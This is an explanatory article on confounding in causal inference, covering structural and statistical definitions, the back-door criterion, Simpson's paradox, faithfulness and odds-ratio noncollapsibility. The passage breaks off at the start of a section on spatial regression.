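# Confounding as causal structure and as statistical association, and what the difference means for interpreting models and studies

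## Association, effect and the two meanings of confounding

Confounding makes it hard to learn about causes from comparisons. Two things may be associated because one causes the other or because a third factor causes both, and a simple comparison of groups mixes these sources of association. The word comes from the medieval Latin *confundere*, to pour or mix together. Epidemiologists have used it widely since the 1970s, and it is also used by statisticians, social scientists and people who study what machine-learning models have learned.

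Writers use "confounding" in two senses. In the structural sense, something influences both the supposed cause (the exposure) and the supposed result (the outcome), so that the association between them differs from the effect of the exposure on the outcome. In the statistical sense, the word covers any third variable that is correlated with both, or that changes an estimate when an analyst adds it to the analysis. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, complain that writers often treat the two senses as identical. In many simple cases the confusion does no harm, because both senses identify the same variable.

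### Yellow fingers and lung cancer

Smoking stains the fingers and causes lung cancer, so people with yellow fingers get lung cancer more often than people with clean ones, though the stains don't cause the cancer. *LUCAS and LUCAP*, made for a machine-learning challenge, gives an artificial version of this example in which a short list of invented probabilities generates every variable. The probabilities have no medical meaning, but because the whole causal mechanism is known, anyone can work out both what the data would show and what an intervention would do.

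In this toy population, about 76 percent of people smoke. Yellow fingers occur in 95 percent of smokers and 23 percent of non-smokers, and lung cancer in 86 percent of smokers and 33 percent of non-smokers. The risk of lung cancer is therefore 0.83 among people with yellow fingers and 0.42 among people without them. These risks are conditional probabilities, written P(Y | X), which describe the distribution of the outcome Y among people who happen to have a given value of X. The difference between the two risks is the association.

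Now suppose someone paints every finger in the population yellow, or scrubs every finger clean. Neither changes who smokes or who gets cancer, so the risk is 0.74 either way, the same as in the population as a whole. This second kind of quantity is written P(Y | do(X)), the distribution Y would have if X were set to a given value for everyone. The causal effect is the difference in this distribution when that value changes.

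The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) defines *do* precisely in *Causal inference in statistics*. A causal model has one equation per variable that determines the variable's value from its direct causes and background factors. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Painting the fingers therefore removes the equation by which smoking colours them but not the one by which smoking causes cancer.

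Pearl sharply separates associational quantities from causal ones. A quantity is associational if it can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables. Correlations, regression coefficients and odds ratios are associational, and so is "controlling for" a variable. Effect, influence and confounding are causal, because a distribution does not contain information about how it would change under an intervention. A table of finger staining against cancer would look the same if the stain were poisonous and smoking harmless.

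### Comparable groups

The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced a second way of writing down effects in 1923. Each person has two potential outcomes, y₁ with the exposure and y₀ without it. The effect of the exposure on that person is y₁ − y₀. Nobody can observe this difference, because each person either has the exposure or does not, so one of the outcomes stays hypothetical.

Averages over groups are more tractable, and it is for groups that Greenland and colleagues define confounding. Let A be the exposed group and B the unexposed one. Write A₁ for the risk in group A as it actually is, B₀ for the risk in group B as it actually is, and A₀ for the risk that group A would have had without the exposure. The effect on the exposed is A₁ − A₀. A study cannot see A₀, so it borrows B₀ as a stand-in. Confounding is present when the stand-in is wrong, that is, when A₀ ≠ B₀. The observed difference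 then splits into two parts:

A₁ − B₀ = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₀ − B₀)

The first bracket is the true effect and the second is the bias. For yellow fingers, the left side is 0.83 − 0.42 = 0.41. The yellow-fingered group's risk would still have been 0.83 with clean hands, so the effect is zero and the bias is 0.41.

The epidemiologist Alfredo Morabia, in *History of the modern epidemiological concept of confounding*, uses a flu vaccine and four types of people to explain what makes the groups comparable. The "doomed" get flu with or without the vaccine, the "immune" never get it, the "causative" get it only if vaccinated, and the "preventive" get it only if unvaccinated. Without the vaccine, the doomed and the preventive fall ill, so A₀ equals B₀ when these two types together make up the same share of both groups. No one can check this directly, because we can't tell whether a vaccinated person who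 stays well is preventive or immune.

Groups are *exchangeable* if swapping them would not be expected to change the results. Random assignment has a special standing in causal research because it produces exchangeability. It makes the bias zero on average across all possible assignments. A particular assignment can still put more people who would get the flu regardless of treatment in one group, and Greenland and colleagues count such a chance imbalance as confounding. Under the narrower structural definition, this imbalance is chance rather than confounding, because a coin toss and the flu have no common cause.

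Under the comparability definition, confounding depends on the question being asked, so a single comparison can be sound for one question and unsound for another. A cancer treatment's apparent effect on five-year survival may be confounded while its apparent effect on ten-year survival is not, if the two groups, left untreated, would have had different survival at five years but the same survival at ten. The difference A₁ − B₀ may also be wrong for the effect on group A but right for the effect the exposure would have had on group B. Finally, A₀ can equal B₀ because several differences between the groups happen to cancel out, though nobody could count on this. There is then no net bias despite the common causes, so confounding is present under the structural definition but absent under the comparability definition.

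### Causal diagrams and the back-door criterion

The comparability definition describes the problem but gives little help in finding its cause. To find it, analysts draw causal diagrams, which *Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research* (Greenland, Pearl and Robins, 1999) introduced to epidemiologists. Each variable is a point, each arrow represents a direct causal influence, and no chain of arrows may loop back to its start. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because an arrow allows for a direct influence of any size, while leaving it out assumes there is none.

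The toy model contains three basic causal arrangements. The first is the common cause, or fork, as in finger colour ← smoking → cancer. A common cause makes its two effects associated, and comparing people within one level of that cause removes the association. Among smokers, the risk of cancer is 0.86 whatever the colour of their fingers.

The model also has an arrow from peer pressure to smoking, so smoking is a *mediator* between peer pressure and cancer. The risk is 0.79 for people under peer pressure and 0.71 for the rest. Nothing in the model influences peer pressure, so this difference of 0.08 is a real effect. It disappears when the analyst compares people within levels of smoking, because the effect runs through smoking. The analyst should therefore adjust for smoking when the question is about fingers but not when it is about peer pressure, and smoking's correlations do not show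 whether it is a confounder or a mediator.

A *collider* is a common effect, as in allergy → coughing ← cancer. In the toy population, allergy and cancer are independent, and 74 percent of people have cancer with or without an allergy. Among people who cough, however, 81 percent of those with an allergy have cancer, compared with 94 percent of those without. An allergy already accounts for the cough, which makes cancer less likely. Holding the collider fixed has created an association between two independent causes. Greenland and colleagues describe a real example from research on estrogen and endometrial cancer. Some investigators compared women within levels of uterine bleeding, hoping to remove a bias in how doctors detected the cancer. But estrogen and cancer can each cause bleeding, so bleeding is a collider. The association between estrogen and cancer shrank drastically, and Greenland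 and colleagues think the stratification itself is the more plausible reason.

These arrangements combine into a general test. A path is any route through the diagram, with or against the arrows, and a *back-door path* is one that begins with an arrow pointing into the exposure. A set of variables S blocks a path in either of two ways: the path passes through a member of S that is not a collider on it, or it passes through a collider such that neither the collider nor anything it affects is in S. According to Pearl's back-door criterion, S is sufficient to remove confounding of the effect of X on Y if

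1. no member of S is an effect of X, and
2. S blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

The first condition keeps out mediators. The second shuts off the routes by which common causes produce association, and it also catches the damage that adjusting for a collider can do. When S passes, the *adjustment formula* turns ordinary data into a causal effect:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) · P(S = s)

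The formula averages the risks among people with X = x in each stratum of S, weighting each stratum by its share of the whole population. The crude risk P(Y | X) averages the same risks but weights each stratum by its share among people with X = x. In the yellow-fingers example, the crude comparison gives smokers a weight of 0.93 among people with yellow fingers and 0.16 among people with clean fingers. The formula gives smokers a weight of 0.759 in both groups, so the adjusted risk is 0.759 × 0.864 + 0.241 × 0.333 = 0.74 for both.

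The formula is only as reliable as the diagram. It also needs exposed and unexposed people in every stratum, and these become harder to find as S grows. If the diagram includes every relevant common cause, the direct causes of X always form a sufficient set, so an investigator who knows why people were exposed needs no other causal knowledge to choose S. People analysing records collected for another purpose seldom know this.

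### The statistical definitions

The statistical sense of the word has several versions, and its users have good practical reasons for them.

The commonest is a checklist of associations. The demographer Guillaume Wunsch (2007), in *Confounding and control*, finds the short form in epidemiological and demographic textbooks: a confounder is a variable associated both with the supposed cause and with its effect. The longer form, which became standard around 1980, has three parts:

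- the variable is associated with the exposure;
- it is associated with the outcome, among the unexposed or within levels of the exposure;
- it is not a consequence of the exposure.

Some authors strengthen the second item and require the variable to be a cause of the outcome. Smoking passes all three tests with respect to yellow fingers, but only the first two with respect to peer pressure. The third test is a causal statement, which no calculation on the data can confirm. The usual checklist therefore combines two statistical tests with one that relies on prior knowledge, and anyone who drops the third to get a purely statistical rule will adjust for mediators.

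Another version is the change-in-estimate rule. The analyst estimates the association between exposure and outcome with and without the third variable in the analysis, and treats the variable as a confounder if the two estimates differ by more than some threshold, often 10 percent. In the peer pressure example, the rule classifies smoking as a confounder because including it lowers the estimate from 0.08 to zero.

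Collapsibility is a more formal relative of the change-in-estimate rule. A measure of association is *collapsible* over a third variable Z if it has the same value in every stratum of Z and in the pooled table. In regression, the corresponding question is whether the exposure's coefficient stays the same when Z is removed from the model. Some writers define confounding as the failure of this property, called noncollapsibility. Greenland and colleagues cite as examples Becher (1992) and Guo and Geng (1995), who call Z a non-confounder if the coefficient does not change. Unlike the change-in-estimate rule, which is applied to a sample and allows a tolerance, collapsibility is an exact property of a distribution and a chosen measure. The same table can be collapsible for the difference between two risks but noncollapsible for their ratio. The odds ratio (the odds of the outcome with the exposure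 divided by the odds without it) can differ between the strata and the pooled table even when there is no confounding.

People keep using statistical definitions of confounding because they require only the data set, give two analysts with the same data the same answer, and can be applied by software to hundreds of variables. The structural definition requires a causal diagram, and in many fields nobody could defend one in detail. An epidemiologist with records of diet, exercise, smoking and drinking, for example, may have no firm view about which habit leads to which. The statistical rules are also often right. Greenland and colleagues show that for effect measures that are averages over individuals, such as the risk difference, confounding and noncollapsibility coincide, provided that the variables form a sufficient set.

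That proviso is causal, however, and Pearl argues that some causal condition is unavoidable. If associations alone could define confounding, an analyst could find the confounders in purely observational data, adjust for them and estimate the true effect without making any causal assumption. This is impossible, so every purely associational definition must fail somewhere. The argument is sound, but it leaves a role for statistics, as a theorem by James Robins shows. Suppose an investigator already accepts, on causal grounds, that adjusting for diet, exercise, drinking and smoking is sufficient for studying the effect of breast implants on breast cancer. The investigator can drop drinking and smoking if drinking is not associated with implants among women alike in diet and exercise, and smoking is not associated with breast cancer among women alike in diet, exercise, drinking and implants.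 The investigator can check both conditions in the data. Investigators can thus use associations to shorten a list of variables that someone has already justified, which is a smaller task than drawing up the list.

### Effects that a design cannot separate

Engineers and agricultural researchers use a third meaning, which is older than the collapsibility sense and has little connection to either of the others. In NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page of the US standards institute's handbook of statistics, confounding means the loss of the ability to estimate some effects separately. Suppose an experiment has three factors, each with a low setting (−1) and a high one (+1), which makes eight combinations. An engineer who can make only four runs may set the third factor in each run to the product of the first two settings. The third factor's column of settings is then identical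 to the column for the interaction of the first two, meaning the extra effect of combining them. Any difference the engineer finds could come from the third factor or from the interaction, and no analysis of those four runs can tell them apart.

The experimenter introduces this confounding deliberately, and it may be a sensible way to save resources. The statistician Ronald Fisher recommended it. According to *The history of confounding* (2002), by the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, Fisher gave some 40 of the 260 pages of his 1937 book on experimental design to "confounded" designs, which give up information about interactions the researcher expects to be negligible. This meaning involves neither hidden common causes nor a change in an estimate when a variable is added to a model. There may be more than these three meanings, since *Confounding in health research* (2001) counts at least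 four distinct concepts for which writers have used the word.

### From Mill to the 1980s

Researchers tried to compare similar groups before they had a word for comparability. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind chose sailors at a similar stage of scurvy, with similar food and quarters, before he gave them different remedies. A century later John Snow argued that London's cholera came from polluted water by comparing the customers of two water companies. His critics replied that the customers also differed in income, housing and height above sea level. Snow could only answer that some 300,000 people had been divided between the companies without their choice and mostly without their knowledge, which is in effect an argument that the two groups were exchangeable.

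The word came from philosophy. In a chapter on the intermixture of effects in *A System of Logic* (first published in 1843), John Stuart Mill drops the simplifying assumption that the effect of one cause cannot be "mixed and confounded" with others. Historians disagree about what he meant. Greenland and colleagues see in it the modern idea of confounding, in which outside influences are mistakenly attributed to the agent under study. Morabia thinks Mill meant causes that modify one another's effects, which is closer to Fisher's concern with interactions.

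In 1903 George Udny Yule showed how pooling tables can create an association. He imagined an attribute that sons do not inherit from fathers, nor daughters from mothers, but that is much more common in one sex. Within each sex the odds ratio between parent and child is 1.0, meaning no association. When the sexes are pooled, the odds ratio rises to 2.4 and the attribute looks hereditary. Other statisticians published similar examples in the 1930s, apparently without thinking the fallacy was a common danger. In 1951 Edward Simpson stated that an analyst may safely ignore a third variable when it is independent of the treatment among people without the outcome, and independent of the outcome among the untreated. His conditions became the core of the epidemiologists' checklist.

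In 1959 the sociologist Leslie Kish used "confounded" for uncontrolled outside variables that get mixed up with the ones under study. Vandenbroucke believes Kish took the word from Fisher, who had used it for a useful device, and applied it to a nuisance, but is not certain how it then reached epidemiology. In the same year Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues addressed a famous suspected confounder without using the word. Fisher had proposed that genotype might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield's group replied that smokers had about ten times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, so a hidden factor would need an even larger effect on the disease to explain this, and challenged the doubters to produce one.

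By the 1970s epidemiology textbooks covered confounding, usually describing it as a mixing of effects, and around 1980 epidemiologists added the third item to the checklist to exclude mediators. In 1986 Sander Greenland and James Robins introduced epidemiologists to Neyman's potential outcomes. In their account, confounding is the difference in risk that the groups would have even without the exposure, and the misleading pooled table that statisticians had studied since Yule is one of its consequences.

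## One table, two causal stories: Simpson's paradox

A third variable can change an estimate without being a confounder in the structural sense. *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (Simpson, 1951) proves this with two stories about a single table of 52 units. In the medical story, the units are patients, classified by sex, treatment and survival. Simpson gave the entries as probabilities (8/52 and so on), so sampling error plays no part.

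| | Survived | Died | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, treated | 8 | 5 | 0.615 |
| Men, untreated | 4 | 3 | 0.571 |
| Women, treated | 12 | 15 | 0.444 |
| Women, untreated | 2 | 3 | 0.400 |
| Everyone, treated | 20 | 20 | 0.500 |
| Everyone, untreated | 6 | 6 | 0.500 |

The survival rate is 0.044 higher for treated men than for untreated men, and the difference is the same for women. In the pooled table, treated and untreated patients survive at the same rate. Men survive more often than women with or without treatment, but they make up only 13 of the 40 treated patients, compared with 7 of the 12 untreated ones. The mostly female treated group therefore starts at a disadvantage, which exactly cancels the gain from treatment. Simpson's paradox now refers to any case in which an association vanishes, appears or reverses when an analyst splits the data by a third variable.

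### Sex as a common cause

Suppose that sex influences both who gets the treatment and who survives, and that nothing else influences both. Sex then passes the back-door criterion, and the adjustment formula gives the effect. Men are 20/52 of the population and women 32/52, so

- with treatment for everyone, 0.615 × 0.385 + 0.444 × 0.615 = 0.510 would survive;
- with treatment for no one, 0.571 × 0.385 + 0.400 × 0.615 = 0.466 would survive.

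The effect is 0.044. The zero in the pooled data comes from confounding, and Simpson also thought that nobody could sensibly reject a treatment that helps both men and women.

*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) supports this intuition with a proof. If an action raises the probability of an outcome in every subgroup and does not change the subgroups' relative sizes, it must also raise that probability in the whole population. Treatment does not change anyone's sex, so its true effect on the population cannot be zero. In Pearl's view, the table looks paradoxical because people read its associations as effects, and effects could not follow that pattern.

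### Blood pressure and playing cards

Pearl's contrasting case replaces sex with blood pressure measured after treatment, and the same can be done to Simpson's table. In this version, the rows for men represent patients with normal blood pressure after treatment, the rows for women represent patients with high blood pressure, and a lottery decided who got the drug. Normal blood pressure is less common among the treated (0.325) than among the untreated (0.583). Since the lottery rules out common causes, the drug must have raised blood pressure in some patients.

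Here blood pressure is a mediator, and the pooled figure is right. At a given blood pressure, the survival rate is 0.044 higher among treated patients. But the drug also moves a proportion of 0.258 of patients from the stratum with better survival to the other, where the survival rate is 0.171 lower. This loss of 0.258 × 0.171 = 0.044 cancels the gain, so a patient deciding whether to take the drug should expect no benefit. Pearl's proviso is not met because the drug changes the sizes of the subgroups.

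In Simpson's own second story, an investigator wants to know whether court cards (king, queen, knave) differ in colour from plain ones. A baby has been playing with the pack, so the investigator also records which cards are dirty. The numbers are the same as in the medical table, with "plain" in place of "treated", "red" in place of "survived" and "dirty" in place of "men". Plain cards are more often red than court cards among the dirty cards, and also among the clean ones. But the whole pack has 6 red and 6 black court cards, and 20 red and 20 black plain ones, so there is no association, and Simpson called this the sensible answer. The baby preferred red cards and court cards. Dirt is therefore a common effect of colour and type, as Pearl notes, citing an analysis of the table by Hernán, Clayton and Keiding (2011), and sorting the cards by dirt holds this common effect, or collider, fixed.

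Simpson did not ask why the sensible answer came from different tables in different cases. The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick took up the question in 1981, using a medical example and one about plants whose height depended on the "treatment". They showed that, with the same data, the pooled table could be the right one to use in one context and the separate tables in another, and that no statistical criterion could determine which. They considered explaining this in terms of causation but decided against it because they thought the concept was ill defined.

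### Why no function of the data can define confounding

The sex story and the blood pressure story share one joint distribution. In the sex diagram, sex comes first and affects treatment, and both affect survival. The probability that a patient is a treated man who survives is 20/52 × 13/20 × 8/13 = 8/52. In the blood pressure diagram, treatment comes first, and the corresponding probability is 40/52 × 13/40 × 8/13 = 8/52. The other seven cells also match. The same holds for any other table, because a joint distribution of three variables can be factored in either order, so each diagram can generate every table that the other can.

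Any rule that uses only the joint distribution of exposure, outcome and third variable to classify a comparison as confounded or unconfounded must give the same answer in both stories, because the distribution is the same. But the pooled comparison is confounded in the sex story and unconfounded in the blood pressure story, so the rule is wrong about one of them. For example, the change-in-estimate rule and the collapsibility criterion classify the comparison as confounded in both stories, since the risk difference moves from zero to 0.044. This is incorrect in the blood pressure story.

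More patients would not help, because the rule already has the exact distribution, while a statistical test has only a sample from it. Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, accordingly say that an observational dataset alone cannot show whether the assumption of no confounding holds. Simulations put the probability of a reversal at no more than about 3 percent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), but the argument does not need one, because a table without a reversal fits both diagrams just as well.

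Measuring further variables does not settle the matter, because the analyst cannot tell from the data when to stop adjusting. Pearl draws a diagram with five covariates in which, for suitable numbers, the estimate changes sign each time the analyst adjusts for one more. The true effect stays the same, so the estimates are alternately right and biased. In a study he imagines, students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades than nonsmokers of the same age, and higher grades than nonsmokers of the same age and parental income.

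### Tests that add an assumption

The argument rules out tests that use only the joint distribution. An investigator who excludes some diagrams in advance can sometimes test the ones that remain.

Pearl proposes such a test in *Simpson's Paradox, Confounding, and Collapsibility* (2013), a chapter of his book on causality. He calls an absence of confounding *stable* if it does not depend on influences canceling exactly. The test applies when the investigator knows that the exposure does not affect Z and that Z affects the outcome. If Z is also associated with the exposure, then either Z influences the exposure or something else influences both, and either way a back-door path runs through Z to the outcome. A gap between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates is then a sign that the unadjusted one is biased, or unbiased only because influences happen to cancel. In Simpson's table, sex meets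 both conditions and post-treatment blood pressure does not, so the same gap is evidence of confounding when Z is sex but not when Z is blood pressure. Agreement between the two estimates does not rule out confounding, because the exposure and outcome may still share an unmeasured common cause.

Causal discovery, a family of methods that infer causal diagrams from patterns of dependence and independence, needs a broader assumption called *faithfulness*. A distribution is faithful to a diagram if it contains only those independences that the diagram's missing arrows imply. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, illustrate it with smoking (X), disease (Y) and their unmeasured common causes (Z), all with variance 1:

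X = aZ + noise, Y = bX + cZ + noise

The covariance of X and Y is b + ac. If it is zero, either smoking has no effect (b = 0) or the effect and the confounding cancel exactly, as they do when b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8. Exact cancellation happens for only a vanishingly small share of the possible parameter values. An analyst who assumes faithfulness rules it out and concludes that smoking does not cause the disease. If the covariance is not zero, the method gives no conclusion.

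If we assume faithfulness, we can sometimes establish that an effect exists by measuring a third variable. Suppose W comes before X and X comes before Y, every pair is associated, and W and Y become independent once X is held fixed. If X and Y had a hidden common cause, X would be a collider on a path from W to Y, and holding X fixed would associate W with Y. Since W and Y are independent when X is fixed, X and Y have no hidden common cause, so X affects Y.

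Treatment and survival are exactly independent in Simpson's pooled data, so an analyst who assumes faithfulness concludes that treatment has no effect. That conclusion is correct in the card story but wrong in the sex story, because Simpson chose the numbers so that the treatment's effect and the confounding by sex cancel. The usual defence of the assumption is that real-world effects are presumably not arranged to cancel in this way.

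Robins and colleagues, including two developers of these methods, showed that near-cancellations are a problem too. A test is *pointwise consistent* if, for each possible state of the world, its chance of a wrong answer shrinks to zero as the sample grows. It is *uniformly consistent* if one sample size is large enough for all those states at once, at least wherever the effect exceeds some chosen size. They proved that when there may be unmeasured common causes, assuming faithfulness allows pointwise consistent tests but not uniformly consistent ones. In the smoking example, changing c from −0.8 to −0.79 makes the distribution faithful and gives a correlation of 0.009. Detecting that correlation at the usual 5 percent level with even odds takes about 47,000 people. With c = −0.799 it takes nearly five million. The effect of smoking is 0.72 in every case. The analyst does not know c, so cannot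 know that any sample is large enough. For the same reason, no valid confidence intervals narrow to the true effect as the sample grows. Randomising the exposure restores uniform consistency, but measuring more variables does not.

This is a worst-case result, and how much it should worry investigators depends on their prior beliefs. The troublesome cases become rarer as the sample grows, and a Bayesian analyst who assigns a fixed positive probability to no hidden confounding will eventually reach the right answer. If that probability is very small compared with the sample size, the Bayesian test remains inconclusive. Robins and colleagues leave the choice of a reasonable prior to subject knowledge, so the analyst must still make, when choosing it, the causal judgement that the test was meant to replace.

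A third kind of test uses data from several places, such as many hospitals. For each hospital, Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, estimate how patients' characteristics affect who gets treatment, and how characteristics and treatment affect the outcome. They assume that these two mechanisms vary independently from one hospital to the next. If frail patients get the drug less often and die more often, and nobody recorded frailty, then treatment partly stands in for frailty in the outcome regression. How well it does so depends on how the hospital allocates treatment, so the two sets of estimates vary together across hospitals. The test looks for this dependence.

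A positive result shows that something is wrong, but the cause could be hidden confounding, a regression of the wrong form, or mechanisms that were never independent, as when well-funded hospitals both prescribe more freely and provide better aftercare. *Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (2026) objects that methods of this kind usually need shifts between environments or extra experimental data, and proposes a test for a single observational dataset. The two-story argument applies to that test as well, so it must rely on an assumption about how the data arose.

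### How much confounding?

Analysts who accept that there is some confounding may want to know how much. Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, note that no measure has universal acceptance. For a linear model of two variables they use the part of the covariance that the causal effect leaves unexplained, squared:

(Cov(X, Y) − α · Var(X))²

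where α is the effect of X on Y. In the smoking example with exact cancellation this is (0 − 0.72)² ≈ 0.52, so the measure registers strong confounding although X and Y are uncorrelated. It can do this only because α is one of its inputs. Two analysts with the same data and different beliefs about α will get different amounts.

Jahn and Janzing use the measure to check causal claims against one another. Suppose every pair among three variables has a correlation of 0.5, and someone claims that each correlation is entirely causal, with the first variable affecting the second and third, and the second affecting the third. Each claim on its own leaves no confounding, but together they make the first variable a common cause of the other two, which should add 0.125 to the correlation between those two. Some hidden confounding must then cancel exactly this amount. Jahn and Janzing treat this as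 evidence against the claims because they postulate that a model with more variables should not need more confounding than its two-variable parts. They present the postulate as an alternative to faithfulness, though it too rules out contrived cancellations. Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, instead measure confounding from shifts between contexts, and try to separate its observed part from its unobserved part.

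### The paradox without confounding

Pearl's approach to Simpson's paradox is to find the right causal diagram and adjust accordingly. Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that this does not cover every case, even though they use "confounding" more broadly than the structural sense allows. They count adjusting for a collider as confounding, and also failing to adjust for a mediator when the question is about the direct effect. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where 44 percent of men and 35 percent of women got in, although most departments showed no significant bias against women. Sex affected the choice of department, and some departments were harder to get into. They call the university-wide comparison confounded as a measure of bias in admissions decisions. In the structural sense, department is a mediator rather than a confounder,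 and the comparison measures the total effect of sex when the question was about the direct effect.

Three of their cases fall outside even the broad usage. In one, trait and group are associated only by chance. Selfish animals average 4 offspring and altruists 3 in group A, and 2 and 1 in group B, so selfish animals have more offspring within each group. But each group has 1,000 members, with 800 altruists in A and only 200 in B, so altruists average 2.6 offspring overall and selfish animals 2.4. If the groups split off from a larger population and ended up with different proportions of altruists by chance, trait and group have no causal connection. Like any chance imbalance, this is confounding under the comparability definition but not under the structural one.

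In another case the supposed cause is badly chosen. Dong and colleagues multiply every count in Simpson's table by ten and use it to describe total cholesterol and heart disease, divided by level of HDL, the protective kind of cholesterol. High total cholesterol is associated with more disease at each level of HDL but not overall. Neither association measures the effect of total cholesterol, because total cholesterol is a sum with no single effect. Raising it through HDL does the opposite of raising it through the harmful LDL. The remedy is to study the two components separately, because no choice of adjustment variables would solve the problem.

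The last case pairs the heights of twenty American children with the mathematics scores of twenty Chinese children, measured every year for six years. Height and score are unrelated within any one year, but both rise over the six years, so the pooled data show a strong association. Dong and colleagues do not treat the year as a common cause, because they hold that time does not cause anything. On their account, each child's height depends on that child's height a year earlier, and the same is true of mathematics scores, so the yearly measurements are not independent units. They concede that this is open to dispute, and someone who counts growing older as a cause could describe the same data as ordinary confounding.

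## Estimates that change without confounding: odds ratios and spatial regression

The change-in-estimate rule failed on Simpson's table because it could not distinguish a common cause from a mediator. It can also fail when nobody disputes the causal diagram. Some measures of association change whenever the analyst accounts for another cause of the outcome, and some regression coefficients change when the analyst adds a term for location.

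### An odds ratio that changes without confounding

Greenland and colleagues construct an example with two populations of 2,000 people. Only population A receives a treatment, and the aim is to estimate its effect on A. In each population, half the people have a characteristic Z that raises the risk of the outcome. With treatment, the risk in A is 0.8 for people with Z and 0.4 for people without it. Without treatment, the risks are 0.6 and 0.2 in both populations.

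Averaged over the two strata, the risk in A is 0.6 with treatment and would have been 0.4 without it. The risk in B is also 0.4, the same as in an untreated A, so there is no confounding under the comparability definition.

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Among people with Z, the odds are 4 with treatment and 1.5 without, a ratio of 2.67. Among people without Z, the odds are 0.67 and 0.25, again a ratio of 2.67. When the two groups are pooled, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, a ratio of 2.25. Adding Z to the analysis raises the estimate by 19 percent, so an analyst who uses the common 10 percent threshold will call Z a confounder.

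The odds ratio shifts because odds grow faster and faster as risk rises, so the average of the two strata's odds is higher than the odds of the average risk. With treatment, the average odds are 2.33 and the odds of the average risk are 1.5. Without treatment, they are 0.875 and 0.67. The gap is proportionally larger with treatment, so pooling lowers the odds ratio.

Both odds ratios correctly describe the treatment's effect. The treatment raises the odds by 125 percent in population A as a whole and by 167 percent within each stratum, but the first number is not an estimate of the second. Greenland and colleagues cite a general result that if Z is associated with the outcome among people with the same treatment, but not with the treatment itself, the odds ratio within strata is further from 1 than the pooled one, unless the pooled one is exactly 1. Adjusting for another risk factor in a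 randomised trial therefore tends to move the odds ratio away from 1. Two trials of the same drug in similar patients can report different odds ratios solely because one adjusted for age and the other did not. Some statisticians who agree on the mathematics call this shift "bias", and use "covariate imbalance" for what epidemiologists call confounding.

### Confounding that leaves the odds ratio unchanged

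A small change to the example produces the opposite error. Suppose population B contains 1,500 people without Z instead of 1,000, and nothing else changes. Now 40 percent of B have Z, compared with 50 percent of A, and the risk in B falls to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. The risk in A without treatment would still have been 0.40, so the comparison is confounded.

The odds in B are now 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625, and the pooled odds ratio is 1.5/0.5625 = 2.67. Within the strata it is still 2.67. Adding Z does not move the estimate at all, and an analyst who relies on the rule will leave Z out and report 2.67 as the effect on the population. The true figure is still 2.25. (An analyst who wanted the effect within strata would have the right number, but only by luck.)

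The odds ratio stays the same because Z is unrelated to the treatment among people with the same outcome, which makes the odds ratio collapsible over Z. Among people who have the outcome, the ratio of those with Z to those without it is 2 to 1 in both populations (800 to 400 in A and 600 to 300 in B). Among people who do not have the outcome, it is 1 to 3 in both (200 to 600 in A and 400 to 1,200 in B). The comparison is still confounded, because comparability requires Z to be unrelated to the treatment in the populations as a whole, where the numbers are 1,000 to 1,000 in A and 1,000 to 1,500 in B.

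### Why risk differences behave better

The same two examples give different results for other measures.

| Measure | Within strata | Pooled, original B | Pooled, enlarged B | True effect on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 2.67 and 2.67 | 2.25 | 2.67 | 2.25 |
| Risk difference | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Risk ratio | 1.33 and 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.50 |

The pooled risk difference equals the true effect in the original example but exceeds it by 0.04 in the modified one. That excess is the gap between the risk A would have had without treatment (0.40) and the risk in B (0.36). A group's risk is the weighted average of the risks in its strata, so when the strata have the same weights in both groups, the pooled risk difference is the weighted average of the differences within strata. Pooling can therefore distort a risk difference only when Z is distributed differently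 in the two groups.

The overall risk ratio of 1.50 is a weighted average of the stratum risk ratios, 1.33 and 2.00. Each stratum's weight is its share of the cases that A would have had without treatment (three quarters and one quarter). The overall odds ratio of 2.25 cannot be a weighted average of the stratum odds ratios, because both are 2.67.

In a regression model that adds up effects on the mean outcome or its logarithm, leaving out a covariate unrelated to the exposure does not change the exposure's coefficient. Logistic regression adds up effects on the log odds, and there the coefficient generally does change. The coefficients with and without the covariate can both be unbiased because they estimate different effects.

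Using a risk difference instead of an odds ratio removes the arithmetical problem, but the estimate can still change without confounding when we adjust for a third variable that is a mediator, as it did with blood pressure in Simpson's table.

### Stomach cancer in Slovenia

Spatial statisticians often have one count per district, and neighbouring districts tend to resemble each other in ways that the measured variables do not explain. An ordinary regression treats the districts as independent and so usually understates the uncertainty. The standard remedy is a model such as

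log rᵢ = α + βxᵢ + ξᵢ

where rᵢ is the relative risk in district i, xᵢ is the exposure, and ξᵢ is a *spatial random effect*, a correction for district i that the model estimates on the assumption that neighbours have similar corrections. In this field, "confounding" came to mean a shift in β when the analyst adds ξ.

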